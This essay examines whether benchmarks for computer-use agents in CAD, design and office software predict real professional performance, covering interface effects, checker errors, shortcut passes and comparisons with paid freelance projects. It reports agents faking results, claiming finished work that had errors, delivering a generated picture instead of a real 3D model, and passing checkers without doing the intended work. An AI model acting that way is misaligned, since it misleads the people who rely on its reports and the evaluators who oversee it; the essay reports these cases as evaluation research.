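MiniWord provides the strongest evidence that scores reflect skill with the interface. The model surely already knew what headings and bold text were, and exploring the program taught it only where to find them. That raised its score from 0% to 37%. The evidence on precise actions is less clear because the researchers also supplied some ready-made techniques. Without those techniques, the model scored only 14% in GIMP and 10% in LibreOffice.

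Liu and colleagues conclude that agents transfer poorly to unfamiliar interfaces. The low scores in Tableau and MiniWord are consistent with that, but the scores in GIMP and LibreOffice were nearly as low. When agents fail almost every task in familiar programs, an unfamiliar layout can't lower their scores much further. To measure the effect of familiarity, the researchers would have to give agents the same easy tasks in LibreOffice and MiniWord. The results are also limited to agents from 2025 or early 2026, each with at most 30 steps per task.

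### Two fields, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures an ability or just the method of testing it. A tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Results for the same trait should agree across methods, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than results for different traits measured by the same method, which is part of discriminant validity. If people's scores on an honesty questionnaire match their scores on a diligence questionnaire better than they match supervisors' ratings of their honesty, the scores probably reflect how people answer questionnaires rather than how honest or diligent they are.

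For agents, the traits could be two fields of work and the methods two interfaces. Zhou and colleagues tested three models both ways, and their percentages convert into these numbers of tasks passed:

| | By clicking | By original commands |
|---|---|---|
| CAD and 3D (49 tasks) | Sonnet 4.6: 31, Opus 4.7: 29, GPT-5.4: 23 | GPT-5.4: 30, Sonnet 4.6: 20, Opus 4.7: 18 |
| Visual design (51 tasks) | GPT-5.4: 24, Sonnet 4.6: 22, Opus 4.7: 19 | GPT-5.4: 24, Sonnet 4.6: 24, Opus 4.7: 21 |

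In CAD, GPT-5.4 ranks last by clicking and first by commands (top row). If the scores mainly reflected knowledge of CAD, the models should rank in roughly the same order either way. In visual design the order hardly changes, but the models' scores are too close together for that to mean much. With commands (right-hand column), GPT-5.4 is first or joint first in both fields and Opus 4.7 is last, as we would expect if the models differed in their skill with commands.

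Three models are far too few for the correlations Campbell and Fiske described, and the incomplete command library distorts the scores in the right-hand column. Still, a firm choosing among these models for CAD would have picked Sonnet based on one test and GPT-5.4 based on the other.

Scores also depend on the harness. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of *WeaveBench*'s 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 14.9%. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same tasks and scoring, Claude passed 13.2% and GPT-5.5 passed 35.1%.

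The equal scores in the OSWorld rerun are weaker evidence than they seem that clicking and commands measure the same ability. They show only that one model could do about as many tasks either way. To show that the ability is the same, researchers would need to run many agents and find that those good at one were good at the other. Even then, stronger models tend to be better at everything, so nearly all the correlations might be high, and it would be hard to tell CAD knowledge from general ability. Agents with unusual strengths, such as a model trained only on CAD, would be more informative than another general model.

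EngiWorld could provide part of the evidence for engineering, since Gao and colleagues built it to apply the same checks to the finished files whether an agent clicks or types. Asking agents to explain the design in writing, without software, would add a third method.

### Does the engineer have to click?

Some researchers regard the GUI as incidental. A customer who orders a bracket needs the right bracket, regardless of how it was designed. *ASIL* (2026) questions whether agents should operate software by looking at screenshots and clicking by default, and proposes working through file formats, scripts and the program's own state instead. ComAct applies the same reasoning to CAD. Engineers also write macros to avoid repetitive clicking, and this doesn't make them less competent. On this view, score differences caused by missing small icons are construct-irrelevant variance, meaning they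 don't reflect professional competence, and a benchmark should let agents use whatever interface works.

On the other side, *Workflow-GYM* argues that professionals perform a large share of their tasks, especially specialised ones, through a GUI. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that many important programs have incomplete or inaccessible programming interfaces, so an agent may have to use the GUI. It recommends that agents use structured commands where these are adequate and the GUI where they aren't. For example, a firm with a 15-year-old simulation program and no scripting licence would get little from an agent that only writes code.

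Some operations also seem to require continuous control of the mouse. A retoucher painting along a cheekbone or a modeller sculpting a face watches the result and adjusts the movement along the way. Most agents get one screenshot before a drag and another after it, so they can't see a mistake until the drag is finished. *Workflow-GYM* gives the example of a line that has to be exactly 152 cm long. The agent drew it, found the length was wrong, tried again, and eventually failed the task.

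That example is weaker than it looks, because many design programs let the user type a length, and an experienced designer would do so. The agent may have lacked knowledge of the program. Tracing an outline is a better example, but OSExpert's agent got around that difficulty too, by calling a separate image-recognition tool to find the object's edge and then clicking a series of points along it. The limit on dragging also comes more from the harness than from the model, and a harness that sent screenshots during the drag could ease it.

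Which side is right depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that an agent understands how to design a bracket, trouble with icons is noise, and the fairest test uses the interface the agent handles best. That trouble does count if the score is meant to show that the agent could take over a particular engineer's computer, with that firm's programs and permissions, because the firm would face the same failures. When a benchmark reports one score for "professional" tasks, it is usually unclear which of these the score is meant to show. Reporting separate scores for the same tasks done by clicking, by commands and with written steps would answer most of the question, but it would require three runs instead of one.

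### How much clicking still holds agents back

The interface now limits the best agents very little in everyday programs. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld, close to the practical ceiling, and Yutori reports that it used only screenshots and GUI actions. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared the two interfaces on tasks from four competitions, using the same model and operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and clicking did better in two of the four.

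The most recent evidence is Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026). Working only from screenshots, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, with partial credit, on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The top models scored two or three points higher with code tools instead of the browser, at a third to a half of the cost. Five of the seven models whose errors Artificial Analysis examined lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving.

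When the agents lost points, it was mostly because they misread the screen. Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and those tasks also account for most of the other leading models' losses. Office files contain few drawn lines, but circuit diagrams and workshop drawings consist mostly of them, so agents with the same weakness could lose many more points in expert software. The agents also seldom noticed their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no problem.

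Speed has improved as well. In OSExpert, agents took 5 to 50 times as long as a human expert. By September, OpenAI estimated from simulated timings that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, less than half the median time for a skilled person.

Evidence from professional tools is thinner and less consistent. *WeaveBench* attributes fewer than 4% of the failures of three leading models to misreading the screen, and many more to stopping early or faking results. It also reports that every capable model did worst in 3D work and design, the fields that depend most on the GUI. This contradicts its own results, in which GPT-5.5 had its highest pass rate in design, passing four of ten tasks. In GoldiBench, judging the picture limited Claude Opus 5.5 much more than clicking did.

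The interface has made the most difference in CAD, where GPT-5 failed every ComCADBench task when it had to click but passed many when it could use scripts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a matched test of the late-2026 models in SolidWorks, so it is unknown how much of that gap remains.

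## How the finished work is judged

When an agent reports that a part or a picture is finished, a checker decides whether it passes. Some checkers are scripts that read files and settings, or compare pixels or shapes. Others are language models with a list of criteria, or people who know the work. They examine different aspects of the result, so they make different mistakes.

### Files, pixels and shapes

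A script that reads the saved file or the program's settings works well when success depends on a definite fact, such as whether automatic saving is on. But it tests only what its author thought to test. Yang and colleagues examined the checkers of several image-editing benchmarks and found that OSWorld's checks for tasks like "increase the brightness" test only the direction of the change, so an agent could pass by brightening a dim portrait too little for anyone to notice.

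For Photoshop tasks, *ProSoftArena* compares the finished picture with an expected one, using the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/*N*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of pixels, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the values of pixel *i* in the two pictures. Identical pictures have an error of zero, and a task passes if the error is below a threshold the researchers set in advance.

One sample task is to remove all the birds from a photograph and then adjust its brightness and colour. Suppose the photograph is grey and measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and an agent overlooks one bird. The bird covers 20 by 20 pixels and is 150 levels darker than the sky, on a scale from 0 to 255. The error is

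400 × 150² / 1,000,000 = 9

A second agent removes every bird but leaves the whole picture 4 levels too bright, which few people would notice. Its error is 4², or 16. A threshold of 10 would pass the picture that still has a bird and fail the one without it, and no other threshold would get both right. Measuring the error only where the birds were would solve the problem, but someone has to think of that for each task.

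Shape comparisons also tend to miss small features, as the widened bracket showed. *DrawScore* (2026) compares several measures for CAD models, including one that uses only points along sharp edges. In the original bracket, the walls of the two holes make up about 2% of the surface, but their rims make up about 13% of the length of the sharp edges, so a misplaced hole affects the edge measure much more. Another of the measures accepts a surface point within 0.5% of the part's size, or about half a millimetre on a 100 mm bracket. That tolerance is fine for a cover, but a hole for a locating pin may need to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

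None of these measures takes into account how the agent built the part, so *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) also requires an editable file.

### When a model is the judge

*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) uses geometric measures for its first three levels, where each task has one correct shape. For its real-world tasks, it uses a model that can read images as the judge, because a good design must also have all its features and suit its purpose. Such a judge typically receives a list of criteria and pictures of the result.

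*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model judge agrees with benchmarks' official checkers. Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from OSWorld and ScienceBoard, then judged its own attempts. Of the attempts it passed, 68% on OSWorld but only 43% on ScienceBoard had also passed the official check. The published error rates imply that the official checkers passed about 24% of the ScienceBoard attempts and the model judge about 33%. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the official checkers, since other researchers later had to revise 37 of ScienceBoard's tasks.

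Sun and colleagues then let the judge inspect the computer itself, for example by opening a file to see whether an edit had been saved, and allowed it to decline to give a verdict. On ScienceBoard, the share of failed attempts that it wrongly passed fell from 25% to 5%, although it declined to judge 30% of the attempts. The judge used the same underlying model as before, so many of its earlier mistakes probably came from limited evidence.

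A model judge can also give inconsistent verdicts and misapply numerical tolerances. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge that scores all 500 tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical answers twice, with the model's randomness set to zero. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40. A benchmark with engineering tolerances should use a script to check whether numerical answers fall within them.

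### Two conditions for a meaningful pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces these problems to two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the checker records a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

A ChemDraw task meant to test chemistry fails the first condition if an agent can pass by typing the compound's name. The pixel comparison that passes the picture with the bird fails the second. A task that nobody can complete also fails the first condition, and a checker that rejects good work also fails the second.

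The researchers turned the conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

The checklist also includes whether a checker verifies what should have stayed the same. If a CAD task is to move one hole, the checker would need to confirm that the agent did not change the rest of the part.

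### Rechecking 150 failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They took 57 from OSWorld and 93 from four benchmarks of web and office tasks. They spread the sample across different agents and, for OSWorld, different applications. For each attempt, they had the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the screenshots.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every attempt as a genuine failure, a good solution that the checker had rejected, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 attempts without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The researchers used the human labels for these 104, with a majority vote where the groups differed, and the models' shared label for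 the other 46.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong verdicts, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because its answer didn't match the expected text. WorkArena, which checks records and fields in a business system, had no wrong verdicts in the sample.

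The 15.3% depends partly on who does the labelling. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, Claude labelled 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 labelled 13.5% wrong, and the two human groups labelled 13.5% and 20.2% wrong. These attempts were harder than average to classify because they included every disagreement between the models. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 good solutions that had been rejected instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

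### Correcting a 40% pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and the audit's error rates apply to its 60 failures. About 6.4 of the failures are good solutions, which should count as passes, and 2.8 are broken tasks, which should not count at all. The corrected rate is

(40 + 6.4) / (100 − 2.8) ≈ 48%

The low ends of the 95% intervals for both error rates give about 45%, and the high ends give about 53%. All these figures assume that the 40 passes are correct, which the audit didn't test because it sampled only failures. If seven or eight of the passes were false, the correct rate would fall back to about 40%.

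The correction also depends on how strong the agent is. If three of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, they account for three of the 60 failures of an agent that passes 40 tasks, but three of the 14 failures of an agent that passes 86. A strong agent's failures are therefore more likely to be caused by broken tasks, and applying the audit's rates to them would correct too little.

There are other reasons the rates may not apply to CAD or design. Dong and colleagues did not audit any expert-software benchmarks. Several of the broken tasks involved search engines that had stopped working or web pages that required users to prove they were human, and neither problem would affect an offline CAD task. Design tasks often have many good answers, so a checker that compares the result with one finished picture might reject far more than a tenth of the good ones. Shape comparisons can also accept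 bad work, such as a plate missing its holes.

Checkers for more technical work can reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 faults in its own checkers. Twenty-four made the checkers reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. One of the lenient checks required success on 90% of 13 circuit designs. Since 90% of 13 is 11.7, an agent could get full marks with 12, and a circuit with a proven fault passed.

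Zhang and colleagues found that faults in the checkers of Agents' Last Exam made them too lenient more often than too strict. They had one model look for faults in the code of 82 checkers and a second model try to refute each one. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The researchers tested 70 of the suspected faults by running the checkers and confirmed 36, affecting 27 of the 82 tasks. Two of the suspected faults weren't real, and most of the other tests were inconclusive.

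About a third of these checkers can give a wrong verdict, but the share of wrong scores may be lower, because a fault found by reading the code may never affect a real attempt. The audit covered 82 tasks that can run without a display, so it left out tasks that depend on a GUI.

### Passes without the work

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study cases in which an agent satisfies a checker without doing the work the benchmark was supposed to measure. A benchmark rules this out if it has what they call protocol validity, which means that an agent can't score well without the intended ability, even by using anything it can read or change during the test.

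A result counts as misleading only if there is evidence that the benchmark made a shortcut available and that the shortcut affected the score. If an agent finds an answer but doesn't use it, its score stands. A score can also be misleading when the agent has done nothing devious, for example if the checker gives credit to an empty file.

They looked for such evidence in 2,385 recorded attempts on 15 benchmarks, mostly in coding, research and web work. The share of attempts with a problem ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on Frontier Science, a set of research questions. Most of the affected attempts on Frontier Science reproduced an answer that was already available instead of deriving it. These attempts were all recorded as passes, so an audit of failures, like the one in July, would have missed them.

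Where possible, the researchers also measured how much the shortcut raised the score:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it

*G*, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.45 and 1.00 in five cases. The researchers already had evidence of a problem in all five, so these values show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. For some of the benchmarks, the samples also consisted of attempts that had looked suspicious. None of the benchmarks was for CAD or design software.

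Whether something is a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to measure. An engineer who finds a suitable bracket in a supplier's catalogue has done the job well and may have saved the firm money. But if a benchmark is presented as a test of the ability to design a bracket, the same result is not evidence for or against that ability.

### Scoring the steps

OSWorld-Pro, by Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and others at Nvidia, divides each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals, and an agent passes only if it completes every subgoal that is possible. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the screenshots and decides which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

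The researchers checked this judge against more than 67,000 labels that trained annotators spent over 5,000 hours producing. It agreed with the annotators on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much worse at identifying impossible subgoals, with an agreement score of 61.9 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for a person. The annotators had experience in labelling computer-use tasks, so the high agreement shows that the judge can follow what happened on the screen, but it is little evidence of whether an engineer or designer would approve of the result.

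Step scores can show where an agent needs to improve. With Claude Opus 4.7, 86% of clicks made progress towards a subgoal, but only 41% of drags and other pointer movements did. With Opus 4.8, the figure for drags and other pointer movements rose to 74%. The two models' overall pass rates were nearly the same, at 76.7% and 77.7%, so a firm that wanted an agent for retouching or 3D modelling, which both involve a lot of dragging, would learn more from the step scores.

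Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task, but it also wasted 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the goal, and a firm would have to pay for those steps too.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took the test as an agent, completed 93.1% of the subgoals and 74.8% of the tasks. If it had failed subgoals independently, it would have finished about half of the tasks (0.931^9.2 ≈ 52%). Its failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, probably because one missed subgoal often blocked the ones after it.

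Scoring steps is harder when there are several good ways to do a task. OSWorld-Pro includes only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones. But an engineer can model a bracket by making a solid plate and cutting the holes, or by drawing the holes in the first sketch. The second method has no separate cutting step to score. Li and colleagues designed the checkpoints in WindowsWorld to accept alternative routes, and a CAD benchmark would need to do the same.

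### What a senior colleague would accept

A part can meet every written requirement and still fail review. A senior engineer might reject a bracket because it needs a special drill, leaves no room to get a spanner onto the bolts, or has dimensions that would be awkward to change later. The instructions may not mention these requirements, since people in the trade take them for granted.

Dong and colleagues recommend that experts write the criteria for acceptable work as well as the tasks. In *neuralCAD-Edit* (2026), five CAD experts rate each edited model from 1 to 7 for its quality and for how well it follows the request, and a score of 5 or more counts as acceptable. The benchmark also reports geometric measures and ratings from an AI model that uses the same criteria.

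Every AI system did worse than the human editors on all of these measures. The checkers and the experts therefore agreed that people did better overall, but they could still disagree about which individual 3D models to accept. The experts saw only the request and seven views of each model, so they could not tell Anna's bracket from Ben's.

*DrawAI* (2026) has a better test of whether someone can use the file. It asks agents to turn flat pictures into editable slides, and five people with at least two years' experience of such work open and score 200 of the results. A score of 2 means the file needs such major repairs that starting again would be better, while a 3 means it is a usable starting point, even if a lot of work remains. For a firm, this difference may matter more than whether the file passes every check, because it determines whether the agent saved any time.

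The same method would work for CAD. Senior engineers could open the parts that a checker had passed, make a typical change to each, and say which they would send back. If the checker passed 40 of 100 parts and the engineers returned 15 of those, the benchmark score would be 40%, but only 25 parts would be acceptable, plus any good ones the checker had rejected. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for SolidWorks, ChemDraw or Photoshop.

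## Whether scores predict performance at work

Criterion validity depends on a measure from outside the benchmark. Researchers could score a group of CAD agents on the benchmark, put the same agents to work in a firm for a few months, and see whether the workshop accepted more drawings from the agents that had scored higher. Having senior engineers re-examine parts that a checker had passed would show how reliable the checker was, but those parts would still come from benchmark tasks.

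A study testing whether agents' benchmark scores predict their performance at work would need many agents. With six, a correlation must reach 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For a correlation of 0.33 to be significant, the study would need about 36 agents. A handful of companies make most of the leading models, so it would be hard to find 36 agents that differ enough to count as separate cases.

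Testing people is cheaper. If a benchmark measures competence in mechanical design, experienced designers should pass most of its tasks, and people who have only followed the program's tutorials should fail most of them. If designers passed 92% and students passed 88% after a weekend of tutorials, the benchmark would mostly measure what the tutorials teach, and an agent's score of 90% would show little more than that the agent can do what they teach. An expert can finish ProSoftArena's timed tasks in about a working day, so testing ten designers and ten students would take roughly a month of paid time in total.

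No expert-software benchmark seems to have reported either kind of evidence. Most have tested only one group, such as the college students who took ScienceBoard. GUI-EDA, the test of single clicks in simulation programs, comes closest. PhD students did much better on it than undergraduates, so the items depend on something people learn, but the PhD students weren't practising engineers.

### What hiring tests predict

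Employers have long used test scores to predict how people will perform at work, and psychologists have checked those predictions. In a work sample test, a candidate does a piece of the actual job, such as turning a part for a machinist or correcting a drawing for a drafter. Researchers then correlate the scores with later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors.

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of hiring research and put the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance at 0.54, the highest of the 19 methods they compared. In 2005 Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland found serious flaws in an influential 1974 review, whose data may have contributed to the 0.54. When they combined all the relevant studies, the average correlation was 0.26.

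Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Roth and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

Roth and colleagues estimated the correlation between work sample scores and job performance at 0.33, which implies a reliability of about 0.62. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates for the main hiring methods, arguing that earlier summaries had corrected too heavily for the fact that firms can only rate the people they hire. They also put work samples at 0.33, below structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40), but they took the work sample figure from Roth and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

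Squaring 0.33 gives 0.11, so work sample scores account for about 11% of the variance in job performance. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half at work is

1/2 + arcsin(0.33)/π ≈ 0.61

Choosing at random would pick the better of two candidates 50% of the time, and the old correlation of 0.54 would raise that to 68%. A firm that hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from odds of 61%, but a manager choosing one engineer will often be wrong. These tests use real parts of the job, and employers choose them for a particular vacancy, so benchmark designers have no obvious reason to expect a higher correlation from tasks that nobody has matched to a particular job.

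### Why a pass is weaker evidence for an agent

Hiring works tolerably well with such a modest correlation because a person who passes usually has other abilities too. A chemist who can draw isopentyl acetate, for example, can usually read its spectrum. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers can also take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted in adults, so they test for what sets candidates apart. They can't assume these basic abilities in AI systems, which may know far more than any person and still fail at something elementary.

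A simple model shows how much depends on skills going together. Suppose a job draws equally on ten skills, a benchmark measures one of them perfectly, and the correlation between any two skills is *ρ*. The benchmark's correlation with performance on the whole job is

√((1 + 9*ρ*) / 10)

With *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.74. If the skills are unrelated, it falls to 0.32, even though the benchmark perfectly measures the skill it tests.

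This may apply less to AI, because better models tend to be better at most things. Their skills may therefore correlate strongly, and a benchmark could well rank agents more accurately than a work sample ranks people. But a correlation concerns only the order of the agents. Ten agents could finish in the same order on a CAD benchmark and in a firm, even if the best of them passed 90% of the benchmark and produced very little that the firm could use.

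The ranking of models can also change between kinds of work. GDPx is a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields.

### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index is the nearest thing to an outside measure for CAD and design. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took over 6,000 hours in total and span 23 fields, including architecture, design and video animation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took 29 hours and cost the client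 $600. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, so AI agents are compared with established professionals.

An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide, as a reasonable client would, whether it is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

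| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered them in July, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which differs from the Center's figure by less than one project. Newer models may well do better.

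Some of the rise comes from the harness. The first agents had an hour per project and little software. The latest three had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The published results don't show how much of the improvement each change produced.

In one CAD project, a client wanted an engagement ring remodelled with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety published Fable 5's work on three projects as examples and says no client would accept any of it as finished.

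The faked bathroom also shows why the index needs human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it so that its pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, but it passed far too much of the newer agents' work.

| Agent | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

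The judge still ranked the agents nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A benchmark can therefore rank agents well even when its scores are a poor measure of how good each one is.

The agents' pass rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken freelancers longer, whereas on OSWorld 2.0 pass rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. A studio therefore can't assume that its short jobs are safer to give to an agent.

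The index also has gaps. Its designers chose projects whose results evaluators could see or hear, and the evaluators inspect the files in a web viewer. They may well miss the problems with Ben's bracket and the burned-in colour change, which appear only when someone edits the file. Each agent gets the whole brief at the start and delivers once, so the index doesn't test how agents respond when a client changes the brief.

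### The same standard, and a very different number

GDPval covers more occupations but less design. OpenAI had experts in 44 occupations, including mechanical engineers, write 30 tasks per occupation. The tasks take professionals about seven hours each on average. Practitioners compare the agent's work with an expert's without knowing which is which.

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score. Practitioners preferred its work to a professional's on 60% of the tasks and called another 14% a tie, for a total of 74%. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 4% of the projects. The 74% and the 4% both measure how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's.

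The difference is mostly in the tasks. GDPval's tasks are largely research and writing, and an agent usually delivers a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index includes 3D modeling, animation and music, and its tasks take people about four times as long as GDPval's and are much harder for agents. A claim that an agent is "as good as a professional" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of work. Even GDPval's overall score may be a poor guide to engineering, because only 30 of its 1,320 tasks are for mechanical engineers, and probably only five of those are in the public set of 220.

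Newer models have probably passed 74%. Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect score would not mean agents could take over the occupations, because the tasks supply all the relevant information and involve no discussion. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

### One employer's own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on the work of its own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agents had to find the relevant context and use several tools, and their work was graded by the same criteria as an employee's. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent.

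Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. All the work had to be revised or rejected. The agents may have met mostly the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean they are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. An engineer who reported the meaningless stress at a sharp inside corner would make the same kind of mistake, and a test that only checked whether the simulation finished wouldn't catch it.

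*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that then led Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard for employees.

This is strong evidence about Epoch but weaker evidence about other organisations, since 11 tasks from one research organisation can't represent a design studio's work. Human colleagues' first drafts often need revision too, so it would help to score some of them against the same criteria.

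In February, none of the attempts at the tasks in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* succeeded. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes ordinary clicking and typing. The agent did part of it but got stuck on the footnotes. Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch has dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its own work.

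### Do the same agents come out on top?

If benchmark scores predicted performance at work, the agents that led on expert software would also lead on paid projects and office work. Too few agents have been tested on both to check this properly. The table shows the overlap for five models, using partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 and full pass rates on the first public set of Agents' Last Exam.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's work tasks |
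|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 24% | 6.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | – | 8.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | about 22% | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | – | – | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 34.2% | – | 65% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are the most useful pair to compare. GPT-5.5, which Sun and colleagues ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored about two points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a difference of three tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 passed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 passed 15, a gap too large to attribute to chance. An animation studio that relied on Agents' Last Exam would have seen no real difference between the two agents, even though Fable 5 did much better on paid creative work.

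The comparison is flawed because safety filters often sent Fable 5's requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 during Agents' Last Exam, according to AI CERTs. Without the filters, Fable 5 might have led on both benchmarks. The benchmarks also use different criteria, since scripts check for specified results in Agents' Last Exam, while people judge the finish of the work on the Remote Labor Index.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored within about five points of each other on OSWorld 2.0 and tied on Epoch's tasks. We would expect this if OSWorld 2.0 predicted performance at office work, but two agents are too few to establish a correlation, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks. The absolute scores are also hard to compare across the two benchmarks. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 as a sign of efficiency gains in real knowledge work, but the model completed none of Epoch's tasks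 to the required standard.

### Trials in firms

The best evidence would come from a firm that assigned some of its jobs to computer-use agents and compared the results with those of its other jobs. Nobody seems to have published such a trial in an engineering, chemistry or design firm. Companies publish success stories, but these lack a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the agents.

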